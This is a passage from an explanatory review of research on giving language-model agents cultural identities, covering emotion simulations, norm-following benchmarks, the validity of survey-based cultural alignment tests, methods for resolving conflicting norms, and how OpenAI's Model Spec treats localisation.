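In *Cross-Cultural Simulation of Citizen Emotional Responses to Bureaucratic Red Tape*, Ni, Liu and colleagues (2026) included Hofstede's cultural scores in the prompts for 200 agents each from Germany, Hong Kong and mainland China. The program drew each agent's six scores at random from around the national averages, so that members of one society would differ. One German agent, for example, scored 41.68 for power distance and 69.1 for individualism. The prompt also described the agent's job, family, personality and political opinions.

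The researchers compared the agents with people in three earlier experiments. The experimenters had told participants that their payment would be doubled. Some would get the extra money at once, while others faced red tape and would have to wait at least 30 days and fill in their details again. Software estimated the participants' emotions from their faces. Among those facing red tape, the strongest emotions were anger, frustration and confusion in Germany, and fear, surprise and anger in Beijing. People in Hong Kong showed no clear reaction.

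The agents received the same scenarios and gave a probability for each emotion. The table shows how closely their three strongest emotions matched the human ones. A score of 1 means all three matched, and 0.2 means only one did.

| Model | Germany, no culture | Germany, culture assigned | China, no culture | China, culture assigned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.16 | 0.18 |
| GPT-5 | 0.93 | 1.00 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
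| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.42 | 0.10 |
| Qwen3-max | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.20 |

GPT-4o matched the Germans perfectly without any assigned culture, so its success can't be due to the cultural scores. Those scores, the biography and the Chinese-language prompt together hardly helped with China and made Gemini's results much worse. No model had fear among its three strongest emotions for China. In Hong Kong, where the agents should have stayed calm, the cultural prompt made two models' reactions more realistic and two models' less realistic. GPT-5 improved the most. Red tape significantly changed half of its emotions when it had no assigned culture, but only 12% when it had one.

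The study covers a single scenario, and reading emotions from a face is different from asking a model to estimate them. The prompts may also contain a mistake. In the published examples, the Beijing and Hong Kong agents have identical scores on all six dimensions, and the Hong Kong agent is applying for a Beijing passport. If the main experiment used such prompts, its Hong Kong agents did not represent Hong Kong.

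Giving each agent slightly different scores also assumes that a model responds to them gradually. *Context-Value-Action Architecture for Value-Driven Large Language Model Agents* (2026) describes a small test of this in which GPT-4o played an IT worker deciding how to spend the evening after an exhausting day. With self-direction fixed at 0.9, the worker almost always went to the gym, whether hedonism was 0.2 or 0.5. With hedonism at 0.6, the probability of going was still 93%. If a model treats cultural scores in the same way, 200 agents with different sets of scores could all behave much alike.

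### Taking on a culture, keeping it or acting on it

An agent that never behaves traditionally may not have taken on the value, or may have taken it on without using it. Experimenters can partly separate these failures by telling the agent the norm. In *NormGym* (2026), an agent joins a group and has to work out an unstated norm while completing a task. Claude Opus 5 completed the task in 95.7% of cases, but completed it and followed the norm in only 55.3%. GPT-5.6 Sol did both in 44.0% of cases, and in 90.7% when the researchers told it the norm, so its main difficulty was working out what the norm was.

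Simulated robots in *NormAct* (2026) had more trouble acting on a norm. They avoided private rooms in 0.7% of cases without a reminder and in 71.3% when the prompt stated the rule. They washed dishes after using them in 0% of cases without a reminder and in 42.7% with the rule in the prompt.

Losing the assigned culture over time seems to be the smallest of the three problems, at least when the program repeats the persona before each reply. The main failure comes at the start, when a biography or a list of values doesn't produce the intended character. Stating the relevant norm often helps, but a discount badge, an instruction to be persuasive or a habit from another country can still lead the agent to act against it. A developer testing a new persona like Farid should therefore begin with its first few conversations, and check both what it does and the reasons it gives.

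## How far can tests of cultural fit be trusted?

Much of the evidence about language models and culture comes from comparing their survey answers with people's. *Randomness, Not Representation* (Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) tested three assumptions behind this method: that a model's cultural leaning is stable, that how well a model fits a culture on some issues predicts how well it fits on others, and that prompts can reliably steer a model towards a culture. The paper tested GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Llama 3.1 405B and Mistral Large, and found that none of the assumptions held in general. Newer models have replaced all five, but later studies have repeated parts of the work.

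### Turning the list upside down

Khan's team tested how stable models' answers were, using 180 opinion questions that people in 15 countries had answered. The team varied the order of the answer options, from "very important" to "not at all important" or the reverse, and asked the models for either the option's number or its full text. On a scale from 0 to 1, the standard deviation between countries, which measures how widely their answers spread, was 0.114. Changing the order or the format often moved the models' answers by more than that. People also react to the order of options, and the experiment had no human comparison, so it doesn't show that models are less stable than people.

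The team also tested whether the models showed cultural preferences when making decisions. GPT-4o rewrote cover letters for technology jobs in opposite cultural tones, such as individualist and collectivist, producing 100 pairs for each of Hofstede's six dimensions. The five models then rated the letters as if choosing whom to hire. The team varied whether the models compared two letters or rated each alone, whether they gave reasons first, how many points the scale had, and whether they played a hiring manager, a job applicant or a career coach. Each change significantly altered the ratings on at least three of the six dimensions.

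The change of role was less trivial than the team intended, because their hiring manager works for "an organization focused on improvement and progress" and so has a good reason to prefer a forward-looking letter. The role had its largest effect on the dimension that matches this preference, long-term versus short-term orientation.

Nguyen and Ahmad (2026), in *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, ran a similar test on 12 models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6. They asked the ten questions behind the Inglehart–Welzel map with 30 different introductions, in a neutral, friendly or combative tone. For each model and question, they added the variation caused by rewording to the random variation between repeated runs, and divided the total by the spread between models. In 49 of 117 cases the result was above 1, so the noise was larger than the differences between models that the test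 was supposed to detect. Changing only the tone moved Mistral-7B, a small model, by 2.4 units on the map, which is about GPT-4o's average distance from the human position when the prompt names no country.

Claude Sonnet 4.6 did well on this measure, with a ratio above 1 for only one question. But it changed its answer in 25 of 29 rewordings of the question about whether homosexuality is justifiable. The ratio for that question was low across the group partly because several other models always gave the highest possible answer. With a neutral prompt, all ten models that answered enough questions to be placed on the map were in its self-expression half, which agrees with the broad finding of earlier studies. The general direction in which a model leans can therefore be trusted more than its exact coordinates.

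A model's measured cultural fit also depends on how its answers are generated. In *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions*, Libovický (2026) let a small Mistral model reason before answering. When the program sampled answers at random, their mean squared distance from American opinion was 0.022. When it always chose the most likely next word, the distance was 0.188. The largest distance between any two of the human populations compared, Germany and Iran, was 0.069. The same model could therefore appear as close to Americans as another Western population is, or further from them than Iranians are from Germans.

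### From one issue to another

To test the second assumption, Khan and colleagues divided 65 countries among the five models. Each model answered Hofstede's 24-question survey as a typical person from each of its assigned countries. A program grouped the countries by their scores on all six dimensions, then by their scores on only some of them. Groupings based on one or two dimensions matched the full grouping hardly better than chance.

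Human scores showed the same pattern, so the result reflects Hofstede's dimensions as much as the models. Someone who knows only a country's individualism score can't infer the rest of its culture either. The experiment also tests the assumption only indirectly, because it compared groupings of countries rather than how close a model's answers were to human ones.

Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling (2026) provide more direct evidence in *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms*. They asked GPT-5, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro to estimate how acceptable people in 90 societies find 15 everyday behaviours in ten situations each. More than 25,000 people had rated the same scenes. The models' estimates matched fairly well which societies are stricter about kissing and flirting, but poorly which are stricter about talking or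 reading a newspaper. A test that covered only kissing would therefore greatly overstate the models' accuracy. Across all 150 scenes, the average correlation with the human pattern was only .23 to .33.

Even a model with a good average fit can combine opinions in ways that people don't. People who want religion to play a stronger role in society, for example, may also be more likely to think that mothers of young children should stay at home. Libovický compared such links between answers. The Mistral setting with the best average fit to American opinion differed from Americans in these links by 1.62, while no two human populations differed by more than 0.95.

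### Steering with a prompt

To test the third assumption, Khan and colleagues told the models to answer the 180 questions as a typical person from each of the 15 countries. The average distance between models and people was 6.14 times the average distance between people of different countries. They then had a program improve the prompt, using half of the questions and their human answers as examples. This reduced the ratio to 1.94, and to 1.38 for the best model. By this measure, a country's opinions were still closer, on average, to those of people from another country than to the answers of a model playing one of its citizens.

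Each country's answer is probably an average, which would make the comparison somewhat unfair. Two countries averaging 2.4 and 2.6 on a question are 0.2 apart, but a model that has to pick 2 or 3 will be at least 0.4 from both. Rounding alone can't produce a ratio of 6, though. Because a better prompt improved the results so much, whether a model is judged steerable depends heavily on how the prompt is written. Wedgwood and colleagues found that country prompts usually helped newer models, including GPT-5.4, but only modestly.

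### Why the middle of the scale looks good

Sukiennik, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *An Evaluation of Cultural Value Alignment in LLM*, had ten models answer Hofstede's survey as people from 20 countries. The models' scores for all the countries were close together and near the middle of nearly every scale. Measured by distance from the human scores, India was the best-represented country. But India's real scores are close to the average across countries, so middling answers would match them well even if a model had no information about India.

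In a made-up example of the problem, four countries have the individualism scores below. One model gives every country a score of 50, while the other ranks the countries correctly but exaggerates the differences.

| Country | People | Always answers 50 | Exaggerates |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 50 (error 10) | 25 (error 15) |
| B | 48 | 50 (error 2) | 46 (error 2) |
| C | 52 | 50 (error 2) | 54 (error 2) |
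| D | 60 | 50 (error 10) | 75 (error 15) |
| Average error | | **6** | **8.5** |

The ignorant model wins. If the tester looked only at country B, it would seem almost perfect.

Sukiennik's team tried to correct for this by dividing each country's distance from the overall average by the models' error. A program that gave the overall average for every country would score 1, because its error would equal that distance. India scored 1.02 and the United States 1.99. Fifteen of the 20 countries scored below 1, so for them the overall average would have been a better guess than the models' answers.

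Eriksson and colleagues avoided the problem by measuring the size of the differences separately from their pattern. In the example, the first model shows no differences, while the second has an almost perfect correlation with the human scores. The four real models estimated differences between societies at 43 to 49% of their measured size. Within a single society they spread their ratings more widely than people did, so they weren't simply avoiding extreme numbers. This result also held for all four models when the researchers reworded the question or changed the scale, which is the kind of check that Khan's team recommends.

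Recent studies still measure fit by the plain distance between a model's answers and people's. *People Are Not Just Their Countries* (Wightman, Bied and De Bie, 2026) compared ten models with 50,116 respondents, mostly in Europe, and scored each model from 0 to 1 on how close its answers were to each person's. If equal numbers of people chose each answer to a five-point question, a model that always answered 3 would score 0.76 by this formula, and one that always answered 1 would score 0.60. The two models with the highest scores, Claude Opus 4.7 and Mistral Large, tended to answer at the midpoint, so their high scores may partly reflect cautious answering.

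### Dilemmas in place of survey questions

One response to these problems is to stop asking models for opinions. Dang and colleagues noticed that 40% of Qwen's survey answers were 5 or 6 out of 10, and that Llama refused up to 30% of the questions. This is why they used two-option dilemmas, such as the one about religious holidays. A program reads the model's raw scores for the letters A and B before the model writes anything. If z⁺ is the score for the secular option and z⁻ the score for the traditional one, then:

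probability of the secular option = e^(z⁺) / (e^(z⁺) + e^(z⁻))

Scores of 2 and 1, for example, give the higher-scoring option a probability of 73%. The model can't refuse, and repeated runs give the same result. The program also randomly chooses which option to label A, in case the model favours one letter.

Forcing a model to choose can also make it appear to have preferences that it doesn't report when given a neutral option. Khan and colleagues asked GPT-4o which of two people from different countries it would rather save. Without a neutral option, its answers produced a ranking of 11 countries, much as an earlier experiment by Mazeika and colleagues had found. With a neutral option, it chose "no preference" every time. Measuring the probability of each answer helps a little, since a model with no preference should give each of two options about 50%. But Dang's team converts 50% to the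 middle of the survey scale, which makes it look the same as a moderate opinion.

Dang's team checked the dilemmas with 65 Vietnamese people, matching three dilemmas to each survey question. Survey answers and dilemma choices were significantly correlated on six topics, most strongly on the importance of God (.65), respect for authority (.58) and homosexuality (.57). The correlation was also significant for independence in children and, in one of two statistical tests, for abortion. The sixth correlation, for trust, hardly confirms the match because it was negative (−.30), which suggests that people who expressed more trust made less trusting choices.

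The support is also uneven. Four of the five topics on the traditional versus secular axis were supported, but only one of the five on the survival versus self-expression axis, homosexuality, was supported in the expected direction. With only 65 people, the study could have missed weaker links. Some dilemmas also measure something slightly different from the survey. The happiness dilemmas, for instance, make people choose between happiness and duty, which doesn't measure how happy they are.

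The check does show that, for about half the topics, the dilemmas capture something Vietnamese people also express in surveys. It doesn't show this for Denmark, India or Mexico, the study's other target countries. Because it tested people, it also can't establish that a model's probabilities for A and B predict what the model would advise or do, a gap that also appeared in the CultureLens tests.

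### Judges that miss the culture

Researchers often use a language model to judge what another model says or does. Ayad, Mitra and Mukherji (2026), in *CuBEs*, examined how such models judge behaviours including political bias, stereotyping and encouraging a user's delusions. They recruited 60 people, five from each of 12 countries, to label 31 short conversations each. In a Filipino example, an AI rejects a folk explanation for an illness but helps the user keep a log of visits and symptoms. The annotators had to decide whether this help encourages belief in the folk explanation.

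The conversations covered 11 questions of this kind, and majorities in all 12 countries agreed on only one. On four questions, some countries gave opposite answers. The automated judges' labels varied less between countries than people's did, and tended towards a single typical view. Gemini 3 Flash, which the team chose as its judge, matched the national majority 67.7% of the time.

Each country's annotators read conversations written for that country, so some of the differences may come from the texts. Five people per country are also too few to establish a national view, especially when they disagree. Agreement within countries ranged from 0.10 in France, hardly better than chance, to 0.54 in Nigeria. The judges tended to do better where the annotators agreed, so some of the judges' "errors" may have occurred where there was no shared view to match.

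Leaving culture out of the test conversations also changed the results. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 8.78 out of 10 for political bias when the conversations specified no country, but averaged 2.72 across the 12 countries. Conversations with no specified country were often about the American divide between conservatives and progressives, while many of the others raised religious or colonial issues. Each baseline score comes from only nine conversations marked by Gemini, but a six-point gap is large enough to take seriously.

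Automated judges can work well for one community and fail for another. In *Toward Cultural Alignment*, five judges' scores for stories correlated strongly with Luo readers' ratings (.82 to .89), but none tracked amaXhosa readers' ratings reliably. In *Do Language Models Understand Igbo Culture?* (2026), the judge gave higher scores than the human annotator on every measure. *CURE* (2025) reports correlations of .72 to .81 between a judge and trained annotators. But 38% of their large disagreements involved distinctions between subgroups and 32% involved conflicts between norms, which are the cases where accurate judging matters most in a cultural test.

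### Testing a new Farid

Suppose a developer builds a new version of Farid from a language model and wants to test whether he behaves like an Iraqi police captain. The tester should first write down the questions, formats and scoring rule, because anyone who chooses them afterwards can pick those that give the model the best score. Khan and colleagues recommend registering such plans in advance, as social scientists do. The plan should vary the order of the answer options, the scale and the tone, and the tester should report the full range of results.

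If the developer tuned Farid on questions about religion and family, the test should use other issues, such as gifts between officials. It should also compare him with a program that gives the same average answers for every country. The test should then include meetings with visitors, because Farid's opinion of alcohol doesn't determine what he will do with a bottle of it. Iraqis of different religions, regions and ages should judge the transcripts of these meetings, and the tester should publish their disagreements along with the average. An automated judge could mark further meetings once its judgements had matched theirs on a sample that included the cases they disagreed about.

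## What should an agent do when norms or values conflict?

When a foreign guest brings Farid a bottle of alcohol, he has no perfect response, so the Iraqis who judge his transcripts may disagree about what he should do. A good host accepts what a guest brings, but an observant Muslim avoids alcohol, so Farid breaks a norm of his own culture whether he accepts or refuses. He also has to decide how closely to expect a foreigner to follow local norms. A real captain's own values might differ from those around him; he might care less about alcohol than his neighbours do. Some local norms also conflict with standards that their supporters want applied everywhere, such as human rights.

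### Two norms of one culture

A CAB file resolves conflicts between norms by adding up their effects. Without a cap on beliefs, eleven courtesies worth 0.9 points each would outweigh the 9.5 points that Farid loses for observance because of the bottle. Even with a cap, a visitor can still outweigh the offence by combining different courtesies. If the file has separate states for familiarity, respect for elders, patience and interest in local food, each with a weight of 3, they can add up to 12 points. An author who adds more minor norms therefore makes a grave offence easier to offset.

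Some compensation is realistic, since people forgive a clumsy guest who is otherwise kind. But a sum lets an agent make up for breaking any norm by following others, and some violations shouldn't be offset this way.

A strict ranking avoids trading norms off against each other. The agent compares its options on the most important norm and looks at the next one only to break a tie. If observance ranks first, no number of courtesies can make up for accepting the bottle. But exact ties are rare when effects are scored in decimals, so the lower norms rarely affect the choice. The agent would choose a response that humiliates the guest over a polite one that scored 0.01 worse on observance.

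Ignoring small differences can leave the agent with no best option. In this made-up example, the agent treats any difference in observance below 0.1 as a tie.

| Response | Effect on observance | Effect on hospitality |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse the bottle | 0 | 0 |
| Let the visitor leave it on the table | −0.08 | +0.3 |
| Take it home for a Christian neighbour | −0.16 | +0.6 |

The agent ranks leaving the bottle on the table above refusing it, because it treats the two as tied on observance and leaving the bottle is more hospitable. It ranks taking the bottle home above leaving it on the table for the same reason. But it ranks refusing the bottle above taking it home, because that difference in observance is too large to ignore, so its rankings form a cycle.

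A filter avoids this. The designer lists a few serious offences, and the agent discards any response that involves one, then uses the sum to choose among the rest. The designer also has to decide what the agent does when every response involves a listed offence.

Trevor Bench-Capon's *Persuasion in Practical Argument Using Value-based Argumentation Frameworks* (2003) uses arguments instead of numbers. Each argument promotes a value, and some arguments attack others. Each audience ranks the values, and an attack fails if the attacked argument's value ranks above the attacker's. Otherwise, the attack succeeds. An argument stands unless another standing argument successfully attacks it.

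The two captains, Farid and Fritz, can serve as two audiences, each with a made-up ranking of values. The argument for accepting the bottle is that refusing it would insult the guest, and this argument appeals to hospitality. Because the captains rank values differently, they treat the objections differently.

| Objection to accepting | Value | Farid (observance > hospitality > honesty) | Fritz (honesty > hospitality > observance) |
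|---|---|---|---|
| Taking alcohol goes against religion | Observance | Succeeds | Fails |
| A gift to an official is a bribe | Honesty | Fails | Succeeds |
| Decision | | Declines | Declines |

The visitor now explains that the bottle is a prize for the station's charity raffle and shows a receipt made out to the charity. This attacks the claim that the gift is a bribe. A designer can rank facts above all values because no ranking of values changes what happened, so the bribery objection fails for both captains. Fritz accepts the bottle, but Farid still declines because the receipt doesn't address the religious objection. A trainee could learn from this to look for the objection that matters to a particular listener. A small change in a score would not show which objection that was.

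The ranking can change. If the identity that matters most to Farid depends on the situation, as in the theories that van Lent and colleagues describe, he might rank honesty first as a policeman at the station but rank hospitality above it as a host at home.

However, the method ignores amounts, so the objection to a crate of whisky counts no more than the objection to a miniature bottle. The ranking also can't settle a conflict between two arguments that promote the same value. If one guest would be offended by a toast and another by its absence, hospitality supports both giving the toast and skipping it. A designer would need something like CAB's numbers to decide between them.

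### Two cultures in one meeting

In Traveller, the Lisbon group's training game, the characters judge the foreign player by their own norms and make no allowance for his ignorance of them. This suits the game's purpose, because Mascarenhas and colleagues designed each scene to bring out mismatches between the player's culture and the characters', and a player who never gave offence would learn little.

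Real hosts often excuse a newcomer who doesn't know the rules. A designer could represent this by having the agent make two separate judgments. The agent's own response should depend on how far an act goes against local norms, so Farid declines the bottle whether or not the visitor knew better. How much the act lowers Farid's opinion of the visitor should also depend on whether the visitor knew the rule. Suppose the offence is worth 10 points and Farid thinks there is a 20% chance that a newcomer knows the rule. He takes off 2 points. Once he has explained the rule, he might raise that chance to 95%, so he would take off 9.5 points for a second bottle.

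Language models already give foreigners some leeway. In *Whose Norms?*, Borah, Augenstein and Mihalcea (2026) gave models short scenes in which one person's preference conflicts with a norm of the country where the scene is set. The models were least likely to let a person follow their own preference when that person came from the country itself, and more likely when the person came from a neighbouring or distant one.

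In the same host country, the models gave more of this leeway to Western visitors than to visitors from the Middle East or South Asia. Someone from Pakistan may know as little about Finnish saunas as someone from Canada, so if the models were only allowing for ignorance, they should treat the two alike. The models may instead associate Western people with personal freedom. The pattern was strongest in Llama and GPT, while Mistral followed the norm almost regardless of who was visiting.

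An agent could also adapt to its partner. If both sides do this, their behaviour can still fail to match, as when a Japanese guest holds out his hand just as his American host begins to bow. A convention that the visitor adapts to the host solves this, and *Whose Norms?* follows it by taking the local norm from the host's country. This convention works best for manners. Farid loses nothing by shaking hands the American way, but drinking with the visitor would mean giving up something he values.

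Online, there may be no host whose norms the agent can follow. If an assistant passing messages between a Dutch manager and a Thai employee softens the manager's criticism, the employee might not realise that the work has to be redone. If it passes on the criticism unchanged, the employee may feel humiliated. The safest course is probably to keep the content, suggest gentler wording and let the manager approve it, because the manager can then take responsibility for both the message and its tone.

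### A person who differs from their culture

*Whose Norms?* was mainly about conflicts between what a culture expects and what someone in the scene would prefer. Borah and colleagues took norms from two existing collections, which cover 75 and 149 countries, and had GPT-4o write a plausible preference that goes against each norm. In one scene set in India, guests should wait for the host before eating, but one guest would rather start while the food is hot. The model being tested has to choose between following the norm and allowing the preference. Varying the countries, ages and genders gives 318,720 versions of the scenes.

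In some scenes, the person acting prefers to break the norm and the other person wants it kept. In others, their wishes are reversed, or both prefer to break it. Most models allowed breaking the norm more often when both people wanted to, but Mistral usually upheld it even then.

Models gave way most often to preferences based on taste, style or identity, less often to those based on health, diet or safety, and least often to those based on comfort, habit or convenience. A considerate host might behave in roughly the same way. But people don't always want to give their real reason, and a guest who asks for a separate plate "for convenience" may be hiding an illness.

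To compare the models with people, the team recruited 200 participants from Brazil, India, South Africa, Britain and the United States and collected 4,098 judgments of 63 scenes. For each scene they judged, participants said what they would do themselves and what would be socially appropriate. The models then did the same. The table shows this comparison alongside the models' behaviour in the main test.

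| Model | Main test | Compared with people |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Allows preferences most often | Follows norms too often |
| GPT-5.4-mini | Often allows preferences | Follows norms too often |
| OLMo-2-7B | Mixed | Allows preferences far too often |
| Qwen-3-4B | Mostly follows norms | Follows norms too often |
| DeepSeek-7B | Mostly follows norms | Close to people |
| Mistral-7B | Almost always follows norms | Close to people |

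Llama, GPT and Qwen therefore upheld norms that people would more often have waived. Oddly, two of these were the most permissive models in the main test, while the most rigid model in that test came close to people here. The two tests used different questions, and the models seem to respond to the wording as well as to the conflict. Errors can also cancel out in an average, so a model that is too strict about shoes and too relaxed about saunas could match people's overall rate while giving bad advice on both.

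The models were poor at identifying which scenes divide people. GPT did best, but its uncertainty had a correlation of only 0.24 with people's. Giving a model the participant's country, age and gender brought overall rates closer to people's for OLMo and Qwen, moved them further away for DeepSeek and changed little for the others.

People disagreed most about scenes set in their own country. Borah's team suggests that people see more exceptions in a culture they know well and have a simpler picture of a foreign one. If so, an agent whose norms come from outsiders' descriptions will probably treat those norms as more settled than they are.

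The country in a scene shifted the models' choices by 7.8%, compared with 1% for age and 0.7% for gender. Llama let personal preferences override norms most often for Australia, Brazil, New Zealand, Canada and the United States, and least often for Bangladesh, South Sudan, Pakistan, Sri Lanka and Saudi Arabia. A Bangladeshi who dislikes a local custom may therefore get less support from the model than an Australian would. The study had no participants from the five countries where Llama was strictest, so it can't show whether people there really are less willing to waive their norms.

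The choice between two answers also leaves out what a tactful person would often do. The hungry guest could ask the host whether to begin. In a scene set in Afghanistan, a woman about to go out with her hosts would rather leave her hair uncovered. Good advice would warn her that the authorities there enforce dress rules for women, but neither answer mentions this danger.

OpenAI's Model Spec, a public description of how the company wants its models to behave, has a rule for part of this problem. OpenAI published a new version in October 2026. According to KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026), a preference the model infers from context must never override an explicit instruction at the same or a higher level of authority. If an assistant guesses from a user's background that she prefers indirect criticism, but she asks for blunt criticism, the assistant should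 be blunt. The model should also distinguish what she has said from what it has inferred, and it should not treat a single request as a permanent preference unless she says so.

A user can decide what she wants for herself, but she can't waive a norm on someone else's behalf. For example, only the host can excuse a guest from taking off his shoes, because the floor belongs to the host. An agent should therefore ask whose interests a norm protects and look for that person's consent. Llama and GPT showed some sign of doing this, since they relaxed norms more readily when the other person in the scene also preferred it.

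### Local norms and fixed standards

Suppose a father asks an AI agent to book a family trip abroad. He wants to use the trip to marry his adult daughter to a man she has refused, and he tells the agent to keep this purpose from her. In his community, parents expect to decide whom their children marry.

The best argument for following local norms is that outsiders often misread them. Someone unfamiliar with arranged marriage might treat every introduction by parents as coercion, when many couples welcome the help. A handful of companies in a few countries build the leading models, and most people affected by the models' judgments had no part in building them. What these companies consider neutral may be local too, since GPT-4o's default answers are much closer to Finland's than to Jordan's. On this view, people who have to live with a norm have a better claim to decide about it than a developer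 on another continent.

But the daughter has to live with the norm too. The norm a researcher records for a community may be what its more powerful members demand of the others, and the people it harms may be too frightened to object. A fixed minimum standard protects them. The Universal Declaration of Human Rights requires the free and full consent of both spouses to a marriage, so an agent that held to this standard would refuse to book the trip. The agent must rule out actions that violate the standard before it weighs the remaining options. If consent were only one term in a weighted sum, enough points for respecting fathers could outweigh it.

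Deciding which minimum standards belong in the floor is harder than defending the idea of one. No country voted against the Universal Declaration of Human Rights in 1948, but eight abstained, including Saudi Arabia, which objected to its provisions on marriage and on changing one's religion. Rights can also conflict with one another, and applying them takes local knowledge. A daughter's silence, for example, can mean agreement in one family and fear of speaking in another. These difficulties are reasons to keep the floor short and to find out what the daughter wants, but they are not reasons to deceive her. The floor also doesn't help with the many conflicts that involve no serious harm, such as disagreements over when to open a present.

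Other researchers look for procedures that let people with different values share the same systems. Sorensen and colleagues (2024), in *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, describe three ways for a model to be pluralistic:

- It can present the range of reasonable answers to a question.
- It can answer from a particular perspective when someone asks for it.
- It can give answers in the same proportions as a population does.

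All three make sense for a model that discusses marriage, but they are less helpful to an agent that has to book the trip or refuse. If three in ten people in the town approved of the father's plan, an agent that matched local opinion would help three in ten such fathers. Presenting only "reasonable" answers would rule out the plan if somebody had already decided that deceiving the daughter is unreasonable, but that decision is itself a floor.

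Leibo and colleagues (2024), in *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence*, start from the fact that people live together without agreeing on values. People instead rely on conventions about what is appropriate for a particular role and setting, and maintain them by approving or disapproving of one another's behaviour. A travel agent and an uncle have different duties towards the father, so an AI agent would need to know which role it is playing. The approach suits everyday matters, where a community can correct an agent that gets its customs wrong, but it is weaker where the community's disapproval keeps the daughter silent.

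Local norms are a good guide for most of what an agent does, and the people who live under them should be able to revise them. The case for overriding these norms is strongest when someone would suffer serious harm they have not consented to.

### What a local version of a model may change

The October 2025 Model Spec (OpenAI, 2025) strictly ranks the instructions that OpenAI's models should follow. The company's root rules come first, followed by system rules, developers' instructions, users' instructions and, last, guidelines. Nobody can override a root rule in a conversation, but even an implicit request can override a guideline. For instance, a user who asks the model to talk like a realistic pirate has implicitly permitted swearing. If two root principles conflict, the model should do nothing. That would be the right response to the father but might be a poor one in an emergency.

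Under the same version, localisation (adapting a model to a country) should never override any principle above the level of a guideline in OpenAI's own consumer products, such as ChatGPT, "except as it relates to legal compliance". A separate set of red lines covers every use of the models and forbids, among other things, helping with persecution, mass surveillance or forced labour.

OpenAI's *Making AI work for everyone, everywhere* (February 2026) says that if a government wants its own version of ChatGPT, that version may change the language or tone, but not the substance or balance of the facts. At the time, OpenAI was testing a version for students in Estonia that used the local curriculum and teaching methods. Under these rules, it could teach Estonian history in the order that Estonian schools do, but it couldn't leave out an episode because the government found it embarrassing.

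A government can require by law an omission that it couldn't obtain by appealing to its culture. In its February statement, OpenAI allows for removing content when a law requires it, and promises that the model will tell the user in each affected answer what type of information is missing and why. The model must also identify anything it adds. The notice lets users know to look elsewhere, which is much better than a silent omission, but it doesn't give them the information. A law against discussing homosexuality with young people would test this arrangement, because OpenAI also promises easy access to safety-critical information, and some of what the law banned might be health advice.

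Mowshowitz (2026) compared the October 2026 version with the earlier one in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* and found the red lines unchanged and the ranking of instructions largely unchanged. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* says the company made the update because more capable models need good judgment in situations their instructions don't cover. The company removed most of its detailed style rules so that style can follow people's preferences, which leaves more room for local manners. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that OpenAI also added a default that models should follow relevant social norms.

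Objectivity remains a stronger default. A user or developer can explicitly ask for a particular point of view, but the model shouldn't adopt one just because it thinks the user wants to hear it. For example, an assistant may argue a government's side of a border dispute if a student asks for it, but it shouldn't do so just because the student lives in that country.

Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and don't show what the model should do in difficult cases. For social norms, the difficult cases are those where a relevant norm is unfair to someone. Newsroom America reports OpenAI's warning that its models do not yet fully behave as the document describes.

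In the 2025 version, OpenAI encourages outside developers who build on its models to follow the localisation rule, but doesn't require them to. A ministry that built its own chatbot on these models would still have to respect the red lines and OpenAI's usage policies, but it could instruct the chatbot to present the national point of view. A citizen who wanted to check an answer would then have to ask ChatGPT or consult another source.

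## Can a culture be loaded like a setting?

A developer who makes a local version of ChatGPT that changes the tone but keeps the facts assumes they can change the cultural part of a program and leave the rest alone. Van Lent and colleagues made this assumption their main hypothesis when they built Farid and Fritz: "it is possible to separate cultural knowledge from task or domain knowledge". If they were right, a developer could turn an Iraqi police captain into a German one without changing what he knows about policing.

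### What a separate file offers

An Iraqi reviewer who has never written a program can read the line about alcohol in Farid's file and say that it is wrong. Separate files also save work. A developer who wants characters from ten cultures in ten jobs can write 20 files instead of 100 separate characters, if each culture file works with each job file. Van den Bosch and colleagues also kept culture separate from personality, so that an author could change one without changing the other.

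Van Lent's team knew that the hypothesis might be only partly true. They wrote that culture obviously has a pervasive influence on behaviour, and that a central challenge was to find out how far a program can isolate it. It is very easy to change a character's face and clothes, slightly harder to change his voice and movements, and hardest to change how he thinks and reacts to people. Citing DiMaggio, they also accepted that a person has several identities and that one of them dominates in a given situation, so an "Iraqi" file may be the wrong one for a captain who is acting mainly as a policeman.

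### Where the task ends

It is hard to say which of Fritz's files should contain the rule against gifts. A police force may forbid them in its regulations, which makes the rule part of his job. But if the rule goes in the shared police file, Farid gets it too. If it goes in the German file, a German shopkeeper built from that file might treat a customer's gift as a bribe. A separate file for German police norms would solve this, but a developer who needed one for every job in every country would again have to write 100 files.

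Some tasks can't be separated from the culture in which they are done. For example, when the agent in Lyon checked a care worker's expenses, the French decimal comma was part of a correct answer.

The evidence from language models is mixed. Namazifard and Galke switched off the neurons for one culture with little effect on a model's predictions about five others, which suggests that the model represents cultures somewhat separately. But when Dang's team steered models towards a country's values, the models also did worse on a general knowledge test. Developers can shift a model's culture, but they can't assume that everything else will stay the same.

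### Do national scores describe anyone?

Developers often fill the culture file with a country's average scores, usually Hofstede's, which originally came from surveys of IBM employees. Brendan McSweeney attacked these scores in *Hofstede's Identification of National Cultural Differences and Their Consequences* (2002). Hofstede replied in *Dimensions do not exist* (2002) that most of the criticisms were old: that surveys are a poor way to measure culture, that one company's staff can't represent a nation, and that the data were out of date.

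Hofstede replied that he had measured differences between countries, which required only similar groups of people in each. He had found the same main differences among 362 non-IBM managers from about 30 countries. By 2001, he had counted more than 400 significant correlations between his scores and independent measures, such as national wealth and income inequality. These findings are good evidence that the scores reflect something about countries, but much weaker evidence about what one person from a country will do. Hofstede said that his model was suitable only for comparing nations. He agreed that nations are not the best units for studying culture, but considered them "better than nothing" because researchers seldom have data on any others.

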